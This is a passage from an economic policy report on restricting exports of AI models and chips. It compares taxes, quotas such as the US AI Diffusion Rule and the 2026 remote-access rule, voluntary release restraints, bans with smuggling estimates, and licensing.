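Steady receipts are a bad sign if the aim is to restrict access. In the zero-cost example, the treasury collects $62.50 from 50 sales, and an agency that watched only receipts would think the policy was working. It should compare the number of copies or tokens going abroad with a forecast made before the tax began. If exports match the forecast and the price abroad hasn't changed, the developer is absorbing the tax.

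A fall in sales can also be misleading, so the agency needs to know which customers have left. If small companies leave and state-linked buyers stay, the tax has removed the wrong customers. Traffic from resellers and new accounts in untaxed countries may come from the old customers under other names.

A developer that pays tax on the price of its weights has a reason to sell them cheaply and charge more for training, support or computing power. Invoices can show this avoidance. If the declared price of the weights drops while the customer's total bill stays the same, the tax base is shrinking without a fall in exports.

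The last sign is that officials approve buyers they would once have turned away. This may happen once a treasury earns a quarter of every sale, because each refused licence then costs it money. The disclosed chip approvals included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. There is no proof that the 25% share influenced those decisions, but an agency could guard against the risk by not giving revenue targets to the people who approve exports.

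## Quotas and voluntary limits

A rice quota limits the number of tonnes exported, but for an AI model a government could count copies of the weights, customers, tokens or the computing power that runs the model. The quota's effect depends mostly on which of these the government chooses.

### What a quota can count

The number of copies is the worst thing for a quota to limit, because one copy can serve many users. In the earlier example, a developer sells 50 foreign buyers a copy of the weights for $5 each. If the government allows only one copy to be exported, the developer can sell it to a foreign cloud company, which then runs the model for the same 50 customers at $5 each. Ignoring the cost of computing power, the cloud company would pay up to $250 for that copy. The number of exported copies falls by 98%, but the number of users stays the same and the developer can earn as much as before.

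At the earlier 1% yearly risk per recipient, cutting recipients from 50 to one lowers the yearly chance of a leak from about 40% to 1%. The 50 customers also can no longer alter the model or remove its safeguards. A quota on copies is therefore a security measure, but a poor way to limit use, because going from 50 copies to one reduces use far less than going from one to none.

Limiting the number of customers works little better. An account may belong to a student or to a company with ten thousand staff, so a developer with a cap on customers would choose the biggest buyers. Resellers can put many users behind one account, and the labs that distil American models have opened thousands of accounts under false names.

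Providers of hosted access already count tokens for billing, so a government could cap the number sold abroad. But a cap on total tokens encourages developers to export their best models. Suppose a million tokens from a small model sell for $1 and cost 50 cents to supply, while a million from the flagship sell for $10 and cost $6. The developer earns 50 cents per million tokens of quota if it sells the small model and $4 if it sells the flagship. With enough foreign demand for the flagship, the developer would stop exporting the small model. Separate caps for each model would prevent this.

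A cap on total tokens may also be far too high to stop the worst users. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, as guessed earlier, Alibaba's distillation campaign used about 300 billion tokens in three months. OpenRouter alone handled 700 times as many in one week of November 2026. A government could halve all foreign use and still leave more than enough tokens for such a campaign. A cap on each customer would limit it more, provided the developer knows who its customers are.

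Computing power is the easiest of the four to cap because it comes from chips, which are physical objects that nobody can copy. American rules measure it in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. A faster chip uses up more of the cap, so exporters can't evade the cap by shipping better chips, as they could if the government only counted chips.

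A cap on computing power also applies equally to hospitals and weapons laboratories, and to American models and Chinese open-weight ones. Developers keep finding ways to get more work out of the same chips, so a fixed cap allows more use every year.

### Who gets the quota rent

Suppose several American developers sell 100 units of hosted access abroad for $10 each, and competition has pushed that price down to their cost. The government then limits sales abroad to 80 units. The table shows the effect at each of the three test elasticities, assuming a straight demand line.

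| Elasticity of foreign demand | New price | Quota rent | Foreign buyers' loss | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $14 | $320 | $360 | $40 |
| 1 | $12 | $160 | $180 | $20 |
| 2 | $11 | $80 | $90 | $10 |

The rent is eight times the deadweight loss in every row, so who receives it matters more than how much value the quota destroys.

A government that gives export rights away, leaving the quota rent with developers, usually allocates them by past sales. This protects established companies from new ones and encourages developers to sell as much as they can abroad before the quota starts, to earn a bigger share. Once they hold the rights, they have a reason to lobby for the quota to continue after the danger has passed.

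An auction moves the rent to the treasury only if developers bid against each other. When a single company makes the restricted model, nobody else has a use for the right to export it, so the company can bid almost nothing. It also has less to gain from a quota, because it was already limiting its sales. For the sole seller in the tax example, a quota of 20 sales would cut profit from $160 to $120.

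An auction would probably also conflict with the American bans on licence fees and export taxes. Unless Congress and the courts allowed one, American developers would probably keep any rent.

### Country allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came closest to a worldwide quota on computing power in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country.

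A buyer's access to chips depended on where it was. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the three tiers of countries to first class, coach and no ticket. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every country in between, including India, Brazil and Malaysia, had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that officials would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and refuse them after that.

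Small buyers could use an exception for low volumes, which allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s.

Large data centre operators could apply to become validated end users, which the government approved in advance. Universal status was open to American firms and some from allied countries. A company with this status could build in most of the world, and BIS confirmed in its FAQ that the company's chips would not count against the host country's allocation. A company with national status would get its own allocation in each country.

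These exemptions would have decided who received the quota rent. Once a country had used up its allocation, a local data centre company without validated status could buy no more chips beyond the low-volume exception, while a big American cloud company could keep building in the same country and charge the higher price. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to shift chips to the largest American cloud companies, and thought total shipments might hardly fall.

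The chip industry disliked the rule for other reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had written it without formally consulting companies (SIA 2025). Chipmakers would rather sell more chips, but their complaint about calibration is partly fair, because a cap set in 2025 for three years depends on a forecast of foreign demand, and demand for AI has been very hard to forecast.

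In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, pointed to a more basic gap in the rule. It did not address the fact that a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them from China without owning any.

The government never enforced the allocations, so it is unknown how well they would have worked. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, and some companies may have thought this lifted more restrictions than it did. A year later, Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips without a licence through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) responded with guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence all along, wherever they took delivery, under a requirement that predated the rule.

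### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The government moved to close Heim's gap on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

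Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP for a single data centre or several that operate as one.

| Limit | TPP | About how many H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: one recipient under the low-volume exception, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| 2025 rule: one middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
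| 2026 rule: supply to listed companies from one data centre | 12 million | 760 |

The 2026 threshold works like a quota for an operator that doesn't want to apply for approval, though it isn't strictly one because officials can approve more case by case. It also covers computing power that the separate limit on Nvidia's shipments to China misses, such as chips in Malaysia.

A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

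The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This exemption helps big American cloud companies for the same reason as the exemption in the 2025 rule, although the limit on supplying Chinese customers also applies to them.

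Ten unconnected data centres could each supply a Chinese company with 750 H200s, or 7,500 in all, while each stayed below the threshold of 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves such customers. A provider can divide users' requests among many sites, but training a frontier model is much harder to divide. The rule should therefore restrict Chinese labs' training abroad more than their hosted services. That may be intentional, since BIS says the aim is to make it harder to train advanced models.

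Some of the criticism is about how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Morrison Foerster also says that some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals are contestable.

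A larger gap is in the United States itself, where a Chinese company may legally build a data centre and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis). Congress could change that. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

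The early costs look substantial. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business is only delayed, so the figure is not an estimate of deadweight loss. But some of the cost must fall on customers who ordered servers in Malaysia and have no connection to China.

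### What Japan's car restraint did

The best-studied voluntary restraint is Japan's limit on car exports to the United States. American carmakers were losing money and customers after the 1979 oil crisis, and Congress was considering a binding quota. In 1981 Japan agreed to export no more than 1.68 million cars a year. The limit rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and the arrangement lasted until 1994.

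Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes (1999) found in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* that the limits on Japanese car exports had little effect on prices in the first years but a large one from 1986. The estimated increase was about $1,200 per Japanese car. In 1983 dollars, American buyers lost about $13 billion and American carmakers gained about $10 billion. Japanese carmakers' profits hardly changed because higher prices roughly made up for lost sales.

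The United States thus lost about $3 billion overall. A tariff with the same effect on imports would have raised about $11 billion, enough to turn the loss into a gain. Washington instead asked Japan to limit its exports, so the exporters kept the quota rent.

The restraint also shifted Japan's exports towards more expensive cars, because it limited the number of cars sold. Robert Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980–81*, attributed about two-thirds of the early rise in import prices to better quality and the rest to buyers paying more for the same car. Later in the decade, Honda, Toyota and Nissan launched luxury brands. A cap on tokens would push developers towards their flagship models in the same way.

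Japanese companies also built factories in America. A Honda made in Ohio didn't count towards the limit, much as a chip in an American data centre doesn't count as an export today.

### Why an exporter might volunteer

As Fung and Korinek noted, a cap on one firm's sales can let both it and its rival charge more. Richard Harris (1985), in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are "Voluntary"*, and Kala Krishna (1989), in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*, showed that both firms may then earn more, which gives an exporter a reason to agree to sell less even without a threat.

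Suppose an exporter and a rival in the importing country sell similar products that cost nothing to supply. Each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is the other's. With no export limit, each charges $4, sells 8 units and earns $32. Neither wants to charge more, because it would lose customers to the other.

Now the exporter promises to sell no more than the 8 units it already sells. As in Harris's version, the rival sets its price first. If the rival raises it, some of its customers will want to switch, but the exporter can't sell to them. The exporter raises its own price until demand for its product is back to 8 units, and this keeps more customers with the rival. The rival's best price is now $4.67, and the exporter charges $4.33. The exporter's earnings rise 8% to $34.67 and the rival's rise to $32.67, both at their customers' expense.

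The exporter gains only from a mild limit. In this example, it would earn less than the original $32 if the restraint cut its sales by more than about 30%. In the Japanese case, Berry and his co-authors found big gains for the American rivals but almost none for the Japanese exporters, so the restraint seems to have weakened competition.

Effects like these help explain why the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards bars voluntary restraints. The agreement lets a government limit a surge of imports only after it has investigated and shown serious injury to its own industry, and the limit should normally apply to every supplier. A private deal with one exporter avoids these requirements, and the buyers who pay for it have no say. Article 11 therefore forbids members to seek or maintain such deals, or to encourage companies to make equivalent ones.

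The WTO's ban on voluntary export restraints probably doesn't apply when a government asks its own AI developers to hold back model weights for security reasons, because no foreign industry is asking for protection from American models. However, no WTO panel seems to have considered the question.

### Restricted releases by AI developers

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although no rule required it to. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software.

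Two months later, an executive order of 2 June created a way for developers and officials to work together voluntarily on releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown the government what its next models could do and, at the government's request, would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners". The company called this a short-term step and expected broader access within weeks.

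This may not have been entirely voluntary. The export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 was only two weeks old, so a developer that received a request in late June could guess what might follow a refusal. Japan's carmakers were in a similar position when Congress was considering a quota.

Both releases also restricted home customers. A company that wasn't on the list of partners couldn't use the model, whether it was in Ohio or Osaka. The cost of a restricted release therefore includes lost sales at home, which an export ban would not cause.

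The Harris and Krishna argument fits these cases badly. A developer that limits a model to a few dozen organisations gives up nearly all its sales of that model, far more than the 30% cut at which the exporter in the example starts to lose. Customers also seem slow to switch when prices change. Lisk's cross-elasticity between proprietary models is only about 0.13, compared with 0.5 in the example, which would shrink the exporter's gain from 8% to 0.1%. A real developer has several rivals, so the effect would be larger, but still small compared with the lost sales.

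A developer may have other commercial reasons to restrict a model. If its data centres are full, selling the new model widely means serving fewer customers of its older ones. Many customers who can't get the new model will buy an older one from the developer, which then loses only the difference in profit. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. These reasons reduce the cost of restricting the model, even without the higher prices on which the trade theory relies.

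Security motives alone could explain what happened. Anthropic said it was worried about hacking, restricted the model best at hacking, and kept selling its others. The developer in June planned to widen access within weeks, whereas a company seeking scarcity profits would want the limit to last.

That reply is convincing for a single developer, but less so for the industry. If all American developers agreed to cut foreign sales by 10%, customers couldn't avoid the limit by switching among them. At the low test elasticity of 0.5, the price would rise by 20% and revenue by 8%, while computing costs would fall. At an elasticity of 2, the price would rise by 5% and revenue would fall by about 5%. A joint restraint could therefore be profitable when foreign buyers have no good substitute. Competition law would normally forbid such an agreement, but a procedure run by the government might shield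 it from that law. Officials who use the June procedure should talk to each developer separately about particular dangers, and avoid anything that looks like dividing up a market.

When a single developer limits exports out of conviction, the greater risk is that the restraint won't last. The developer loses money every month while its rivals gain customers, and the danger returns as soon as a rival offers an equally capable model. Japan's voluntary restraint on car exports to the United States lasted 13 years, but Zhipu's open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on cyber exploits after about five months.

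### Signs that a quota or restraint is failing

A quota that works should make the product more expensive abroad than at home. If there is no price gap, either foreign demand was already below the limit or buyers are getting the product another way. For computing power, officials can watch the rent that foreign data centres charge for restricted chips. If exporters use the whole quota but rents don't rise, that suggests smuggling or good substitutes.

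Trade statistics can reveal smuggling more directly. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. By comparison, ByteDance and Tencent had legally received about 20,000 H200s by late August.

One sign that restricted servers are reaching China is that it records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. The gap arises partly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary ones. The exact number of restricted servers reaching China is uncertain,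 but it is hard to rule out a large number.

Officials should also look for data centres just below the limit. If many new sites supply Chinese customers with 11 or 12 million TPP each, operators are probably splitting up larger orders. Under a cap on tokens, the equivalent warning sign is a shift towards the most capable models while the total number of tokens stays within the limit.

A voluntary restraint fails at its main purpose once the excluded customers can get the same ability elsewhere. Developers and officials can check for this by testing each new rival model, including open-weight models, on the same dangerous tasks. If a rival model can do them, the developer is losing sales without protecting anyone.

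There is reason to be suspicious if restraint continues after that point, if the partner list fills up with large customers who have no particular role in security, or if several developers' foreign prices rise soon after they all agreed to hold back.

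## Prohibitions

Under an export quota, officials must choose what to count and who may sell, and exporters lobby over both choices. A ban avoids these decisions and can be written in one sentence, but it can still be hard to comply with. When the US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, the company switched the models off for Americans too.

A ban also removes the sales that a tight quota would leave. In the earlier example, 50 foreign buyers each pay $10 for a copy of the weights, with an elasticity of 1. The first ten buyers to leave as a quota tightens value the copy at $10 to $12. The last ten, whom only a ban excludes, value it at $18 to $20. They may include a hospital with much to gain and the weapons programme that worried the government, both of which would keep buying under a tax or a quota.

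Unfortunately, the buyers who value a product most also have the strongest reason to buy it illegally.

### How elasticity sets the reward for evasion

Suppose the banned product is a chip, so smugglers have to bring in each unit separately. Before the ban, 50 foreign buyers paid $10 each. After it, only 10 units get through, and the price rises until only 10 buyers are left. If demand is a straight line with elasticity e at the old price, each $1 rise drives away 5e buyers, so the price has to rise by 8/e dollars to drive away 40.

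| Elasticity of foreign demand | Illicit price | Smugglers' extra income on 10 units | Smuggling cost per unit that stops the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $26 | $160 | $20 |
| 1 | $18 | $80 | $10 |
| 2 | $14 | $40 | $5 |

The last column follows because no buyer will pay more than 10/e dollars above the old price. If smuggling a unit costs more than that, counting the risk of prison, nobody will do it. If enforcement raises the cost to $8, smuggling stops at an elasticity of 2, but 10 of the original 50 units get through at an elasticity of 1, and 30 at 0.5. A ban is therefore much easier to enforce on something with good substitutes than on something buyers can't replace.

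Stricter enforcement makes each successful delivery more profitable. At an elasticity of 1, halving the flow from 10 units to 5 raises the illicit price from $18 to $19 but cuts smugglers' total extra income from $80 to $45.

A ban that leaks 10 units has much the same effect on the market as a quota of 10. The same buyers get the product at the same price, but smugglers collect the quota rent and the government has no say in who the buyers are.

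### Why the premium disappears for weights

Smuggled chips stay expensive because buyers can't copy them. A thief who had the only foreign copy of a model's weights, and could stop customers from sharing it, would earn the most by selling to many customers. In the example, the thief would make $500 at an elasticity of 1 and about $560 at either 0.5 or 2. Elasticity therefore hardly affects the thief's reward, although it changes the chip smugglers' reward fourfold.

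But a thief can't sue a customer for passing the file on. Once a few customers share it, the price falls to almost nothing and, as in the earlier example, twice as many foreigners have the model as before the ban. Stopping 80% of attempts to steal a file may achieve nothing, because one success can supply everyone, whereas stopping 80% of smuggled chips keeps most of them out of the country.

Because the resale market for stolen weights is poor, a state is probably a more likely thief than a criminal gang. A state can benefit from using the model rather than selling it, and has good reason to keep the theft secret.

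### Estimates of chip smuggling

The United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

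Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounted the total for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up on the guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume each one handled, which gave 700,000.

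Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged missing computing power comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme, and in March they announced the arrest of a co-founder (Fortune, 2026). The indictment specifically traces $510 million of servers to China. The other case rests on a gap of about 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported and what Nvidia found in its data centres. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have.

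Other estimates are similar, but they share methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that work and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS method, so agreement between the three is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The SemiAnalysis estimate, which implies about a million chips, draws partly on trade statistics and covers a later period.

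Even with this much smuggling, the ban seems to have restricted supply. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although this excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. If a fifth of the original quantity were getting through, as in the example, a premium of 50% to 100% would imply an elasticity of 0.8 to 1.6. Nobody knows the real fraction, so this is only a check that the test range of 0.5 to 2 is plausible.

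Washington's temporary ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, led buyers to smuggle stronger ones. Before the ban in April 2025, Nvidia had sold China H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s, or at least 14,000 a month. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of AI chips during roughly three months of the ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or some 15,000 a month. Some of that smuggling would have happened anyway, but it was about as large as the legal trade the ban stopped. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington moved to lift the ban in July.

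### The December 2026 testimony

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them to China.

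Huang's testimony didn't narrow the estimates of how many chips have been diverted. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), who works at the Council on Foreign Relations and favours strict controls, calls this the most important question of the hearings and says Huang could not or would not answer it. McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

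As the investigations continue, senators have raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What happened when people lost access to ChatGPT

Anyone evading a ban on hosted access has to keep evading it, because the provider can close the account. The best natural experiment comes from Italy, where the data protection authority suspended ChatGPT over privacy concerns for most of April 2023. This was a ban by the importing country, but it shows what happens when users suddenly lose a model.

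*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, compared over 8,000 users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. It found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

The researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users and compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain for four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant change in overall output, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their code and less experienced programmers produced slightly more than before. Interest in tools that bypass internet blocks jumped within days.

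A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find a loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' coding output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer window is probably the better guide because coding projects take weeks. However, beginners lost the most output in this study but gained in the shorter one.

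*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian financial analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italians' reports showed fewer signs of AI writing. A summary by the fund manager Mirova puts the fall in forecasts at 29%.

These losses came from removing one product while others, such as GitHub's coding assistant, still worked in Italy. Models were also much weaker in 2023, so programmers who now hand whole tasks to an AI agent would probably lose far more than 6% of their output if a ban removed every good model.

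OpenAI's refusal to serve China, Russia and several other countries is closer to an export ban. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for its effect in scientific writing. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's writing patterns, such as frequent use of the word "delve", and ran it on preprint abstracts. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

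Scientists who write in a second language have more use for ChatGPT, which could explain why use was higher in countries with restrictions. So Bao and his co-authors compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher in those with restrictions. The gap also appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public. But polishing an abstract takes only a few requests, so the study provides little evidence about whether a company could run its business on a banned model.

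The Italian analysts may have complied because their employers did. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid tools that bypass blocks on their networks. An export ban aimed at a rival state can't rely on employers to enforce it, because the employer may be the one that wants the model. The ban may work best against ordinary foreign companies, which are usually not its target.

### Rare earths after 2010

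Over several years, buyers can also respond to a ban by learning to do without the product or making their own. China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are the best-known test of this. In 2010, when China was almost the only supplier, it cut its export quotas by 40% after a territorial dispute with Japan.

After China restricted rare earth exports, world prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). China relaxed the restrictions in 2015 after losing a WTO case.

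Manufacturers outside China responded by patenting many more ways to use less of these metals or replace them. Their exports then grew unexpectedly fast in industries that depended heavily on rare earths. For each standard deviation of extra dependence, an industry's annual export growth rose by an additional 0.35 percentage points between 2010 and 2018, compared with the years before the crisis. The same industries in China had no such gain, although they had plenty of the metals.

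Alfaro and her co-authors estimate that new technology removed almost all of the loss that China's restrictions caused other countries. China still came out slightly ahead in their model, so the restrictions didn't make it poorer, but they failed to hold back foreign industry. Importers fared better than Fung and Korinek expected in 2013. They thought a restriction would discourage innovation among foreign manufacturers, except in finding substitutes, and that a breakthrough in substitutes would make the policy self-defeating.

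When manufacturers can't easily replace an input, its price rises a lot, which makes it more profitable to invent ways of using less. Demand elasticity may therefore rise from 0.5 in the first year to 2 after several years. In the smuggling example, this would lower the illicit price from $26 to $14.

New suppliers made less progress. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says China's share of production fell from over 90% to about 70% by 2014. But mining is the easier part of the business. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, says that in 2024 China still refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of the magnets, up from about half in 2005.

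The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* reports that some carmakers had to cut production when China restricted exports again in April 2025. China still had most of its power over buyers 15 years after first using it. One likely reason is that it relaxed the earlier restrictions after five years, before rivals had built enough refineries. China might have lost more of the market under a longer ban.

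### Chinese chips and models after the US controls

Critics of the American chip controls think the controls are giving China a reason to build its own industry. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. Chinese researchers also shifted towards techniques that need less computing power.

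The increase is small, about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and the study shows only an association. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and drew developers everywhere to language models. China had also made technological self-reliance a priority in earlier five-year plans, so it might have built up its chip industry anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

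Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. Nvidia gains if Washington agrees, but the argument has some force, because a Chinese lab that writes its software for Huawei's chips may not switch back to American ones.

Supporters of the controls reply that a rival industry takes years to build, and that the delay is valuable. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought more than twice that much computing power into China that year, which suggests that Chinese chips were still a poor replacement.

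However, Chinese chip production is growing. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei builds its own factories. If that forecast is right, a ban will be worth less each year.

Lifting the ban might not stop China from replacing American chips either. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow up to a million H200s into China, which is more computing power than the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Few arrived, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. Since Beijing turned away legal chips to protect its own industry, it would have pursued substitutes with or without a ban.

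The chip controls seem to have delayed China's hardware much more than its models. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. A Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits after only five months. McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least another 18 months. A delay that long would matter for chips, but today's models will be old by the time it ends.

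A ban on exporting American models would probably drive buyers to rivals much faster than the chip ban did, because they can download a model such as Qwen without anyone having to build a factory. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that the recent growth of open-weight models in scientific research is concentrated in Chinese families, especially Qwen. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that use of open and closed models both grew after R1 appeared, with many customers still paying several times more for a closed model. A ban would stop American developers from serving such customers abroad.

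### Weights that are already public

A ban can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, so it mostly restricts law-abiding companies at home.

The foreign copies may also improve. Jin et al. compared official open-weight releases with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions matched or beat the original on standard tests, and small models gained the most. A government that bans a model a year after its release may therefore be banning a weaker version than those already in circulation.

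Governments have had more success controlling what runs on their own computers. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar rule for its state administration that July. Such rules can protect official data, but they don't reduce anyone else's access to the weights.

After a developer releases a model's weights, an exporting government can still stop it from publishing its next model or from hosting the current one for foreign customers. To keep the weights from spreading, the government has to decide before the developer releases them.

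### Signs that a ban is failing

If a ban on chip exports produces no price gap, that suggests smuggling or good substitutes, as it does under a quota. Officials need to know which, because better policing helps only with smuggling. For weights, a cheap foreign copy is enough to show that the ban has failed.

Officials can also compare use in banned and permitted countries, as Bao and his co-authors did. If use is just as high where the product is banned, the ban mainly costs the developer revenue. Surveys are less reliable, since people may not admit to using a banned product.

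Patents can give early warning of substitution. After 2010, manufacturers were patenting ways to use smaller amounts of rare earths well before new refineries could compete with China's. The equivalent for AI would be a series of foreign studies on training with fewer chips, or a shrinking delay between an American model and a foreign one that can do the same dangerous task.

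## Licensing of weights and access

Licensing is the only one of the five instruments that lets officials approve a sale to a hospital and refuse one to a weapons programme, because they judge each buyer instead of setting one price or quantity for everyone. They will sometimes make mistakes, and the damage from a wrong approval depends on whether the buyer receives the model weights or only access through an account.

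Wrong refusals also destroy more value per lost sale than a tax does. A tax drives away the buyers who value the product least, but an official who mistakenly refuses an honest applicant doesn't know how much that applicant would have gained. Suppose 50 foreign buyers pay $10 for hosted access that also costs $10 to supply, with an elasticity of 1. A tax that drives away five of them destroys about 50 cents of value per lost buyer, while refusing five at random destroys an average of $5 each. Both losses double at an elasticity of 0.5 and halve at 2.

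### How a licensing scheme works

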